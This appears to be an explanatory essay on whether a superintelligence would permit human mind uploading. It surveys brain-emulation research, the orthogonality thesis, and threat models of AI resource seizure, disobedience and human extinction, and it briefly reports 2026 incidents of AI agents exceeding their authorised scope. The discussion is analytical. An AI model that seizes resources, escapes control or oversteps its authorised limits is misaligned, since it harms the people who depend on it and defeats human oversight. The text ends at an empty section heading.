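# Whether a superintelligence would let humans upload their minds into virtual worlds

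## What uploading is and what permission would involve

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure that would transfer a person's mind from a living brain to a computer. The result, an upload, would be a running emulation of that person's brain, meant to think and remember as the person does. It would perceive and act through a virtual environment, a simulated world in which it has a simulated body. Nobody has uploaded a human, or even a mouse.

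A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking and planning. If one is built before uploading is possible, it could end up controlling most of the world's computers, energy and industry. Anyone who wanted to leave their body for a simulated world would then need its help, or at least its tolerance, and could not rely only on human laboratories and laws, as people usually imagine. Whether the agent would allow it depends on what it wants, how many resources hosting people would take, what it could gain from them and whether it had anything to fear from them. Even a benevolent agent would have to decide what it thinks about consciousness, personal identity and consent.

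A superintelligence could in principle be any non-human agent, artificial or extraterrestrial. Nearly all the literature is about artificial ones, since companies are trying to build them and nobody has found extraterrestrial life. No superintelligence exists yet, so most of the evidence consists of arguments, estimates and thought experiments. But brain emulation has laboratory results, which show fairly precisely what people would be asking for.

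### From a brain to a running program

Uploading would rely on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The distinction would matter to anyone bargaining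 with a superintelligence, since a convincing likeness would presumably be much easier to make than an upload.

Making an emulation starts with preserving the brain. A technician pumps a fixative through the blood vessels to lock the proteins in place and stop decay. A machine then cuts the tissue into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and electron microscopes photograph each section in enough detail to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, uses a polymer to swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the same structures.

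The next step is tracing, in which software aligns the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people have to find these mistakes by eye. Maximilian Schons, a physician who led the 2025 report, says in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The result is a connectome, or wiring map.

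A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a cell fires, and an electron microscope picks up very little of the chemistry that determines these properties. Modellers therefore have to choose an equation for the neuron and assign working properties to every cell and synapse. A simple equation, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats the cell as a store of charge that fills with incoming signals, leaks over time and fires when it passes a threshold. More detailed equations track the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Even a simple digital neuron has hundreds of adjustable values, which modellers usually set by comparing the model with recordings of real neurons firing.

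Those recordings have to come from a living brain. Hospital methods such as fMRI and EEG are too coarse to pick out individual neurons. Electrodes and fluorescent dyes can, but only for some of the cells and only with surgery or genetic engineering. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best whole-brain recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. They expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. They propose instead to learn from small animals how structure determines function, then infer the missing values for large brains from structure and molecules alone. Nobody has yet shown that this works.

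The last step is to run the model and connect it to a virtual body. Programmers feed signals from the virtual world into the model's sensory neurons and translate the output of its motor neurons into movements of the body. Those movements change what the body senses, and the cycle repeats. Running a human-scale model this way would take something like a large data centre on present hardware.

### Ways of scanning, and a different kind of virtual life

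All of the above describes destructive scanning, which destroys the brain it records. Every existing wiring map came from dead tissue. A person who uploads this way gives up the biological brain and cannot return to it if the emulation turns out badly.

Non-destructive scanning would read the same detail from a living brain and leave the owner alive, alongside an upload who remembers the same childhood. No existing instrument comes near the required resolution. A third proposal, gradual replacement, is so far only a thought experiment. Surgeons or very small machines would replace neurons one at a time with artificial devices that have the same inputs and outputs, while the person stayed awake. Once the whole brain was artificial, its contents could move to other hardware. The three procedures feel very different to most people who imagine undergoing them, and philosophers disagree about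 which of them a person would survive.

Immersive virtual reality differs from uploading in that the biological brain stays alive and a machine connects it to a simulated world, as in *The Matrix*. A superintelligence could offer this to people who are reluctant to be scanned. It would have to keep the brain fed, oxygenated and healthy, and the brain would continue to age unless medicine stopped it. Nobody could copy the person or run them faster or slower.

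A brain scan could also be stored without being run. The stored scan may contain everything needed to make an upload, but it is only a record, and nobody lives in it.

### How far the work has come

The largest complete wiring map of an adult brain is the fruit fly map that a team led by Sven Dorkenwald published in 2024. It covers 139,255 neurons, according to Barrientos's *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*, whose title claims much more than the science supports. The same year, a group at Berkeley used the map to build a working model of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. When they stimulated its taste neurons with simulated sugar and let the activity spread along the wiring, the firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model reproduced feeding and grooming, but it did not fly, learn or court, and the modellers had silenced most of the virtual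 brain to keep it from interfering.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. The company's much more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a combination of existing parts. The Berkeley model serves as the brain and exchanges signals every 15 milliseconds with an existing virtual body, which has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. A real fly has over a thousand neurons that carry commands from brain to body. Eon uses a handful of them to control the virtual body, through links the team chose by hand. The walking comes from controllers trained to imitate real flies. Visual signals reach the brain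 model but hardly affect what the fly does (Eon calls them "decorative"), and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. The company adds that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* goes further, arguing that the body model accounts for most of the fly's lifelike movement. If the body model already contains routines for walking and grooming, the brain model needs only to switch them on, and a random signal could produce lifelike behavior. A preprint released two weeks after Eon's announcement supports this argument. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how, in that work, a neural network based on a worm's wiring drove a digital fly's body. In Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*,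 a virtual fly walks, flies and steers by sight under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. Lifelike movement is therefore very weak evidence that anyone has emulated a brain.

What would be better evidence? Carboncopies asks whether the model's internal activity matches that of a living fly, for example in the circuit that works as its compass, and whether it carries the memories of one individual. By the second test nobody has uploaded anything. Some of Eon's own advisers seem to agree about the word: Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

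A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped densely is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with roughly 120,000 neurons. The estimated price of mapping the whole brain has dropped sharply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Schons, in the Asimov Press essay, now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. He credits expansion microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and a Google tracing program that cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. Later in the essay he estimates that a first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions, so the $100 million is best read as the optimistic end of his range.

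Emulating a brain takes more than mapping its wiring. Schons guesses that a first convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and arrive some time in the 2030s, provided that someone first succeeds with a brain of under a million neurons. For a human, he guesses tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. Both guesses are very uncertain: the cost could easily be ten times higher, and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The human figure also depends on prices continuing to fall. At current equipment costs, he extrapolates that the first human wiring map alone would cost around a hundred billion dollars.

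In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. The simulation ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses, so the simulation tested computers more than neuroscience.

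Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from data pooled from many brains and without any particular person's memories. Uploading a specific person is a further step, and he gives no date for it.

### Would a preserved brain still hold the person?

If destructive scanning is the only route, much depends on whether a dead but well-preserved brain still contains its owner's memories. Certain heart operations give some reason for optimism. Surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and patients wake with their long-term memories and personality more or less intact. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, take this as a sign that long-term memories and personality are stored in the brain's structure, which can stop working and start again. Short-term memories probably do not survive the interruption.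 Worms have also kept learned behaviour after freezing and revival, though *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) notes that no independent group has replicated that experiment, and a worm's nervous system is tiny.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about a brain preserved with fixative and cold under ideal conditions. The median respondent gave a 41% probability that it would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. People often shorten this to a 40% chance that the brain "keeps its memories", which is a stronger claim. A separate question was whether one could in theory use such a brain to build an emulation that reproduces the original's long-term memory behaviour. The median probability was 40% given recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if scientists had also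 recorded the individual's own brain cells beforehand.

The median answer to the decoding question was 41%, but answers clustered around 75% and around 10%, so relatively few respondents held a view close to the median. Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, but they disagreed about how fine a scan would have to be. Response rates were low, at 12% among memory specialists and 7% in the larger group of conference attendees.

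*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026), a later study by the same team, asked 334 American physicians about a hypothetical patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with brain structure intact down to the synapses. Their median estimate was a 25.5% probability that enough memory and personality remained for revival to be technologically possible, even in the distant future. This estimate concerns whether the information survives in an ideal case, not whether anyone will be revived, and it does not specify revival as an upload. When asked more loosely whether preservation might allow some form of revival, 28% found the idea plausible and 47% implausible. Several hundred people are in preservation worldwide, few of them under conditions like those in the question, and none has been revived.

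Both surveys measure opinion on a question that no experiment has settled. One of the three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation (biostasis is another name for this kind of preservation). Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that uploading is nonsense or the view that only engineering remains.

### The supplier and the gatekeeper

The neuroscientists' median estimates gave human emulation a 10% chance by about 2075 and an even chance by 2125. People who work on emulation tend to expect it sooner. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a timescale of a few decades. Schons predicts the late 2040s, and even with his full 50 years of slippage, the date would fall before 2125. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the survey specified an emulation whose behaviour is indistinguishable from the original brain's, while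 Schons means a generic brain.

On any of these estimates, humans will not be able to upload themselves for a good while. If a superintelligence arrives before then, people would be asking it for the technology as well as for permission to use it. It is unclear how quickly it could provide the technology. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work as much as enthusiasts hope, because the slow steps involve handling tissue, and the chemistry can't be rushed. That argument applies most strongly to AI that assists human laboratories. A superintelligence with its own factories could build thousands of microscopes and run many experiments at once. It would still have to find out which biological details matter, and it might need to study many brains to do so.

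So "would it let us?" covers several different things that the agent might do.

A superintelligence could forbid uploading, which means stopping people who could otherwise do it, for instance by closing the laboratories or denying them computers.

A superintelligence could ignore human plans for uploading, which may still be harmful. It might leave Earth's laboratories alone, and research would continue at a human pace. Or it might take the land, power and raw materials that humans depend on, leaving nobody alive to upload.

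Allowing is more deliberate. The agent knows what people want to do, leaves them enough computers and energy to do it, and does not interfere. With present technology, people would still have decades of research ahead of them, so being allowed to upload would do very little for a sixty-year-old with a bad heart.

To help that person, the agent would have to provide the upload itself, which means preserving the brain, scanning it, working out the missing properties and running the result. It would probably also become the host, meaning whoever controls the computers on which uploads run. A host can pause an upload, copy it or change its surroundings, so people who accept this help would depend heavily on the agent. The agent could avoid this by giving them the machines as well as the method.

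Finally, a superintelligence could upload people who never asked for it. It might do so because it thinks living in a body is too dangerous, or because it wants to use the Earth for something else. If the scanning is destructive, this would kill people's bodies without their consent, even if the superintelligence believed it was saving them.

An agent could give different answers at different steps. It could scan everyone by force and then never run the scans. It could provide uploads for the dying and forbid them to everyone else, or let people upload but not let them make copies of themselves. Permission to run also has to last, because an upload needs hardware and electricity from its host for as long as it lives, and a host that agrees at first may later change its mind.

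## What people assume about a superintelligence's attitude to humans

What a superintelligence would do about uploading depends on what it wants, and most people who discuss the question already have an assumption about that. Some imagine a wise machine that is kind to everyone. Others expect it to ignore humans, leave for space, keep people as pets, follow orders or kill everybody. Each view has serious defenders, and each implies a different answer for someone who wants to upload.

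### Would a very intelligent agent be kind?

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) describes, without endorsing, a hopeful argument based on Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being is also fully moral. If rationality increases with intelligence, then machines should become more moral as they become more intelligent, and a rapid growth of machine intelligence would bring a "morality explosion". Such a machine would presumably take a request to upload seriously, and help if it thought uploading was good for the person.

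The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is roughly that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, which it wants as a step towards something else. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. That skill works equally well for any goal, so a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi forever. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

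The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if certain moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might never form those beliefs. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still be an excellent planner, which is what would matter to anyone who had to deal with him.

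The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people treat the possibility of a hostile AI as evidence that one is likely, and so overstate the risk. Bostrom also says that a superintelligence that calculates pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare, but this is a guess about engineering and does not follow from the thesis. It is also less obvious for systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing than for a program with a goal that someone typed in.

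Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a superintelligence could start with a silly goal and reason its way out of it. A person brought up to count grains of sand could one day ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. They think an agent that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking should be able to ask the same question. They argue that the usual case for AI catastrophe relies on two meanings of "intelligence": a general kind, which lets the machine escape human control, and a narrow skill at finding means to a given end, which explains why it never questions its goal.

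Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goals, but argues that it would judge them by the goals it already has. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible and is considering whether to protect ecosystems instead. It has not changed its goal yet, so it compares the two options by the number of paperclips each would lead to, and will nearly always stick with paperclips.

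An agent does sometimes have reason to change its goal. In Häggström's example, a more powerful agent threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser complies, it is guaranteed a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. It changes its goal because doing so produces more paperclips, not because it has learned that ecosystems matter. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) treats cases that depend on the agent's surroundings as counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal in any environment. These cases don't refute the weak version, on which the two can be combined in some environment.

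### What if there are moral truths to discover?

Believers in objective morality will object that Häggström assumes his conclusion. They will argue that if some goals really are better than others, a wise enough agent would see that and give up a goal like making paperclips. Häggström admits that his argument is a bit circular here, since it takes for granted that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind.

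He then asks what would have to be true for moral discovery to protect people. There would have to be objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them (he calls this moral cognitivism), and any such agent that knew them would have to act on them (moral internalism). Philosophers dispute all three claims. If only the third is false, a superintelligence could know that killing people is wrong, much as an atheist knows the rules of a religion, and still kill them. Bostrom adds that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

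*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes intelligence, the ability to pursue a goal, from wisdom, the ability to judge whether the goal deserves pursuing. If that is right, a superintelligence need not be wise, so we can't conclude that it would be good even if a wiser mind would be. But the paper concedes that the boundary is blurry and that wisdom is much harder to measure than intelligence, so the evidence for separating them consists of individual cases.

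*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the thesis on the grounds that intelligence in living things developed to serve their values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It concludes that a mind with superhuman intelligence and an arbitrary goal is highly unrealistic. This may well be right about animals, but the values in question serve the organism that has them. Chalmers observes that systems which evolved by maximising their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to another species. The argument therefore makes a superintelligence less likely to have an arbitrary final goal such as making paperclips, but not much more likely to be kind to humans.

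Humans could also fare badly if a superintelligence discovered the moral truth. Häggström considers a possibility from a later book by Bostrom, that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and so only pleasure and suffering matter. Human brains produce very little pleasure per kilogram compared with the optimal arrangement of matter, which Bostrom calls "hedonium". A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to convert everyone into hedonium. Human uploads would presumably be inefficient too, so it would refuse to host them. If the moral truth instead gives great weight to people's choices about their own lives, the superintelligence would probably host them. Its decision would therefore depend on which morality it discovered.

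An intermediate position, which Häggström credits to Stuart Armstrong, is that an agent's goals might drift towards one of several stable end points. On this view, a superintelligence could become benevolent by reflection, but only if its makers had given it initial goals that would drift towards a benevolent end point.

### Would it leave people alone?

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber thinks superintelligent machines would have better company than humans. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that frogs are mostly interested in other frogs and politicians in other politicians, so superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in each other. People do not kill ants just for being less clever, he adds, and there are still far more ants than people. (Another interview with him carries the headline *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very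 interested in us*, in The Hindu, which is hard to square with the frogs.)

Comparing humans to ants is not very reassuring, because a builder with nothing against ants still pours concrete over their nest. Ants do well as a group because they are small and hardy, and because people have no use for most of the ground they live in. Humans need farmland, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures. Uploads would need computers and electricity, which a superintelligence is likely to want more of.

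Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would want more matter and energy for almost any final goal, because it could turn them into faster computers, backups and defences. This applies even to goals that sound modest. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then build instruments to check the count repeatedly. Each check would raise its confidence by less than the last, but the agent would have no reason to stop if using more resources sacrificed nothing it cares about. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to defend it.

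Indifference does not imply tolerance, because an indifferent agent has a reason to take the things people depend on and no reason of its own to spare them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) connects this to orthogonality, arguing that if intelligence guarantees no particular final goal, it does not guarantee an aversion to power either. Chalmers does not expect humans to survive in the long run alongside an AI that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence.

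The argument has limits, some of which Bostrom states. Expansion is only worthwhile if technology makes it possible with few resources, and an agent that suspects it has powerful rivals faces strategic problems that nobody understands well. An agent might also have a goal that includes using few resources. People disagree about how much an agent would have to care about humans for that concern to outweigh the value of their resources, since those resources could be a tiny share of what the agent can reach.

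Perhaps a superintelligence would leave Earth. Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050, says AI expert* (2017) quotes Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will see little point in staying in the biosphere, will go where the resources are, and will colonise the Milky Way in a couple of million years. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* reports a keynote speech in which he points out that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and says that the rest will not stay unused. Earth does hold a very small part of the available resources, but an agent built here would probably start with Earth's mines and factories because they are the closest. And if its machines went on to collect most of the sunlight, somebody would have to make sure that they left a gap for light to reach Earth.

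Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, thought even machines that start out in space could cause trouble. In a prediction archived by Elon University, humans live on Earth as a pampered "retirement community" while companies run robot laboratories in space. When a company goes bankrupt, its unsupervised robots become "superintelligent wildlife" that plunders local materials to make more machines.

If a superintelligence left for good, people could keep trying to develop uploading at their own pace, without its help or any ban from it. If it left behind working scanners and instructions, it would be doing humans a considerable favour, which indifference alone wouldn't explain.

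### Would it keep people as pets or in a reserve?

People often use the pet analogy in conversation but much less often develop it into an argument. The pseudonymous A. Nobody comes close in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggesting that a superintelligence might keep a small human population as emergency caretakers, who could repair its machines if a solar flare or electromagnetic pulse knocked out its electronics. It would control their numbers and reproduction, and keep them comfortable because contented people have no reason to rebel. But A. Nobody concedes that the superintelligence could almost certainly design something better for the job, and might decide that even a few humans were not worth the risk.

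If a superintelligence did keep humans as caretakers, on this argument it would not let them upload, because they are useful to it as biological beings. A solar flare that disabled its other systems would disable the uploads too.

Häggström quotes Bostrom's proposal for a larger version of the reserve. If people had to choose between what is best for humanity and what would create the most pleasure in the universe, they could let the superintelligence convert almost everything into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals. This is a proposal for what the designers of a superintelligence might aim at, and it gives a superintelligence that already has other goals no reason to set anything aside.

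Both analogies also rely on human motives. People keep pets because they enjoy their company, and they protect wild animals because they find them beautiful or think they have a right to exist. Bostrom warns against assuming that an artificial mind has motives like these. He borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and didn't consider whether an insect would.

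Even a superintelligence that wanted to look after humans might not let them upload. If it valued humans as a biological species, it might try to keep them in their natural state, as a warden does with wild animals, and see uploading as the loss of a specimen. If it wanted to preserve human minds with as few resources as possible, it might upload people who would rather stay in their bodies.

### Would it destroy everyone?

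In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that a superintelligence will, with high probability, kill everyone if development continues on its present course. They expect it to do so because it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its makers intended, and not because it hates people. They think most possible goals leave no room for other minds. In a parable by Soares, an AI burns the biosphere for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows in which human-shaped figures dance, with nobody there to watch or to feel anything. From the outside, such a place might look a lot like a virtual world full of uploads.

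Some people are less troubled by the idea of AI replacing humans. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. They also cite a report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, expected humans to merge with machines, after which many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Uploading might count as a kind of merger, but uploads would be unlikely to win that competition because they are copies of human brains.

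People disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that gradual development and countermeasures will keep the risks manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow sample, but in the rest of the literature, too, people who accept the same premises reach very different probabilities. Häggström defends the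 orthogonality thesis and the argument about resources, yet in 2021 he put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at around 10%. His personal estimate allows for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence.

### Would it obey, and whom?

Many people who expect to benefit from superintelligence assume that it will do what its operators tell it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first group to build a superintelligence will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The paper cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that whoever controls superintelligence will quite possibly be able to seize power from anyone without it. Chalmers includes obedience to human commands among the values that designers should try to instil,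 alongside concern for human survival and well-being.

Yampolskiy objects that permanent control of a superintelligence is like a perpetual motion machine. As Koçak and colleagues describe his argument, guaranteeing safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more while modifying itself. This is a good argument that a superintelligence's owners could never be sure it was obedient, but it doesn't show that an obedient one is impossible.

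In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope that people had authorised. AI systems therefore don't always behave according to the values developers try to train into them, which is a reason to doubt that obedience comes easily. Chalmers anticipated this difficulty, pointing out that developers who create an AI through learning can choose its starting state, learning algorithm and rewards, but do not directly control the result. The incidents do not show what a superintelligence would want, however. An agent may overstep because it misunderstood an instruction, because it pursued an assigned task too single-mindedly or because it has a goal of its own, and its behaviour alone often doesn't reveal which. Nor does anyone know whether a superintelligence would come from the same training methods.

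If designers do manage to build a purely obedient superintelligence, it will have no view about uploading, and whoever commands it will decide. That might be a company's directors, a president or a general. They could offer uploading to everyone, sell it, keep it for their supporters or ban it on religious grounds. They could also order the superintelligence to spy on the uploads it hosts, and it would obey.

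Uploads might live for centuries, and they would depend on every later commander as well as the one who first let them in. Amadori and colleagues note that even a state that won the race to superintelligence might not remain internally stable. A coup could give control of the machines running the uploads to someone who wants to use them for something else.

The wording of the orders matters too. Chalmers warns that an AI with the goal of fulfilling human values might do so by changing those values. If a well-meaning commander ordered an AI to make sure that everyone who wanted to upload got to, the easiest way to comply might be to stop people from wanting to upload.

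### Four kinds of agent

For someone who wants to upload, how much weight a superintelligence gives to human lives and whose wishes it follows matter more than whether it is aloof, restless or fond of pets. The table sorts agents by those two factors. "Slightly concerned" means the agent prefers humans to survive and would use a very small share of its resources to help them survive. Real agents could be mixtures. For example, one that obeys its commander might also refuse to harm people.

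| Kind of agent | What it wants for humans | What it makes of a request to upload |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing. People matter to it only as a resource, an obstacle or a means to something else. | It has no reason to help unless it gains something, perhaps through trade with other agents. It may take the computers and energy that uploading needs. |
| Slightly concerned | Survival, at a very low price. | It may agree if hosting is cheap enough. It may also choose a cheaper form of survival than the person asked for, such as a stored scan that it never runs. |
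| Benevolent | Lives that go well. | It wants to help, but first has to decide whether the upload would be conscious, whether it would be the same person and whether the person has really consented. It could refuse out of concern. |
| Obedient | Whatever its commander wants for them. | It does as its commander orders. The person has to persuade the commander, and every commander who comes later. |

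## What hosting uploaded people would cost

Whether an agent that cares only slightly about humans would host them depends on how much hosting would set back its other goals. Uploads would use energy for as long as they run, and scanning billions of people at the start could delay whatever else the agent wants to build. The energy would be easy to calculate if we knew how much computing a brain needs, but nobody has settled that. The delay would probably matter far more than the energy, at least to an agent with plans beyond the solar system.

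### The power bill

A simple formula gives the power, in watts, that a population of uploads would use:

power = number of people × FLOP/s per brain × (1 + environment share) ÷ operations per joule

FLOP/s means arithmetic operations per second, the usual measure of computing speed. The environment share is the extra computing needed for the virtual environment, as a fraction of the computing needed for the brain. Operations per joule measures the hardware's energy efficiency. The best AI chips now perform roughly 10<sup>12</sup> low-precision operations per joule, not counting the energy used for cooling, and the examples below use that figure.

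The number of people could rise quickly, since an upload is much easier to copy than a body. The host can also change the FLOP/s per brain by running uploads faster or slower. At half speed an upload uses half the power, and it would notice only by looking at a clock outside its own world.

The environment share depends partly on how much of a body an upload needs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people think a faithful emulation needs a close copy of the original body, because a person's motor skills are tuned to the length and weight of their limbs and their temperament depends on hormones. Others think a generic body would do, because identity lies in long-term memories and personality, which the brain holds. The world around the body probably takes less computing, since many uploads can share it and the program only has to work out the parts someone is looking at, as video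 games do. Even an environment share of 10 would raise the total cost only elevenfold, which is small compared with the uncertainty about brains. The examples below set the environment share at zero.

### How much computing one brain needs

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, where he worked, he concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which ranks civilisations by computing power, uses 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s and gives the range in the literature as 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>.

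Neither figure estimates the computing an upload would need. Carlsmith estimates the computing needed to do what a brain can do, which a program might manage without resembling anyone's brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* says its figure is a unit of comparison, not a claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second would match what the brain's regions do, but that emulating the brain's individual parts would take about 10<sup>19</sup>. He got the larger figure by multiplying 10<sup>16</sup> synaptic events per second by a thousand calculations for each.

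Estimating the computation neuron by neuron shows where such differences come from. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the simplest common model, leaky integrate-and-fire, takes 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to between 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's figure. But this model leaves out much of what neurons do, such as firing in bursts. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per neuron per millisecond, or around 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for a brain at the upper end. That still treats each neuron as a single point. To follow signals along the neuron's branches, a model has to divide the cell into compartments, and each one adds more computation. Two to five compartments may be enough in many cases,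 although some models use thousands.

Simulating the synapses could take more computation than simulating the neurons. A human cortex has about 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. If each one is modeled as a fixed number, the computer only has to look it up when a signal arrives. But real synapses produce a response that rises and fades, and they grow stronger or weaker with use. Updating every synapse once per millisecond to model these changes would take 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, even with only one operation per update.

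Simulating a brain in finer detail than cells and synapses would take enormous computing power. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues set out to update, estimates 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a model of the average activity of groups of neurons, 10<sup>30</sup> for one that follows protein complexes inside each cell, and 10<sup>43</sup> for one that follows single molecules. Simulating every atom would take even more. Chemists who do this for a single ion channel usually cover less than a few millionths of a second, while many of the channel's important movements take thousands of times longer. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such simulations to help choose values for simpler models, not to run brains.

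The resources needed to run an upload depend on how much biological detail a particular person's memories and character require, which only experiments can settle. A superintelligence that understood what a circuit of neurons computes might be able to replace the circuit with a few lines of efficient code. But each replacement would make the program less like an emulation and more like a simulation that produces the same outputs by a different process. A superintelligence trying to save energy may not be the best judge of how many circuits to replace.

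### Eight billion uploads

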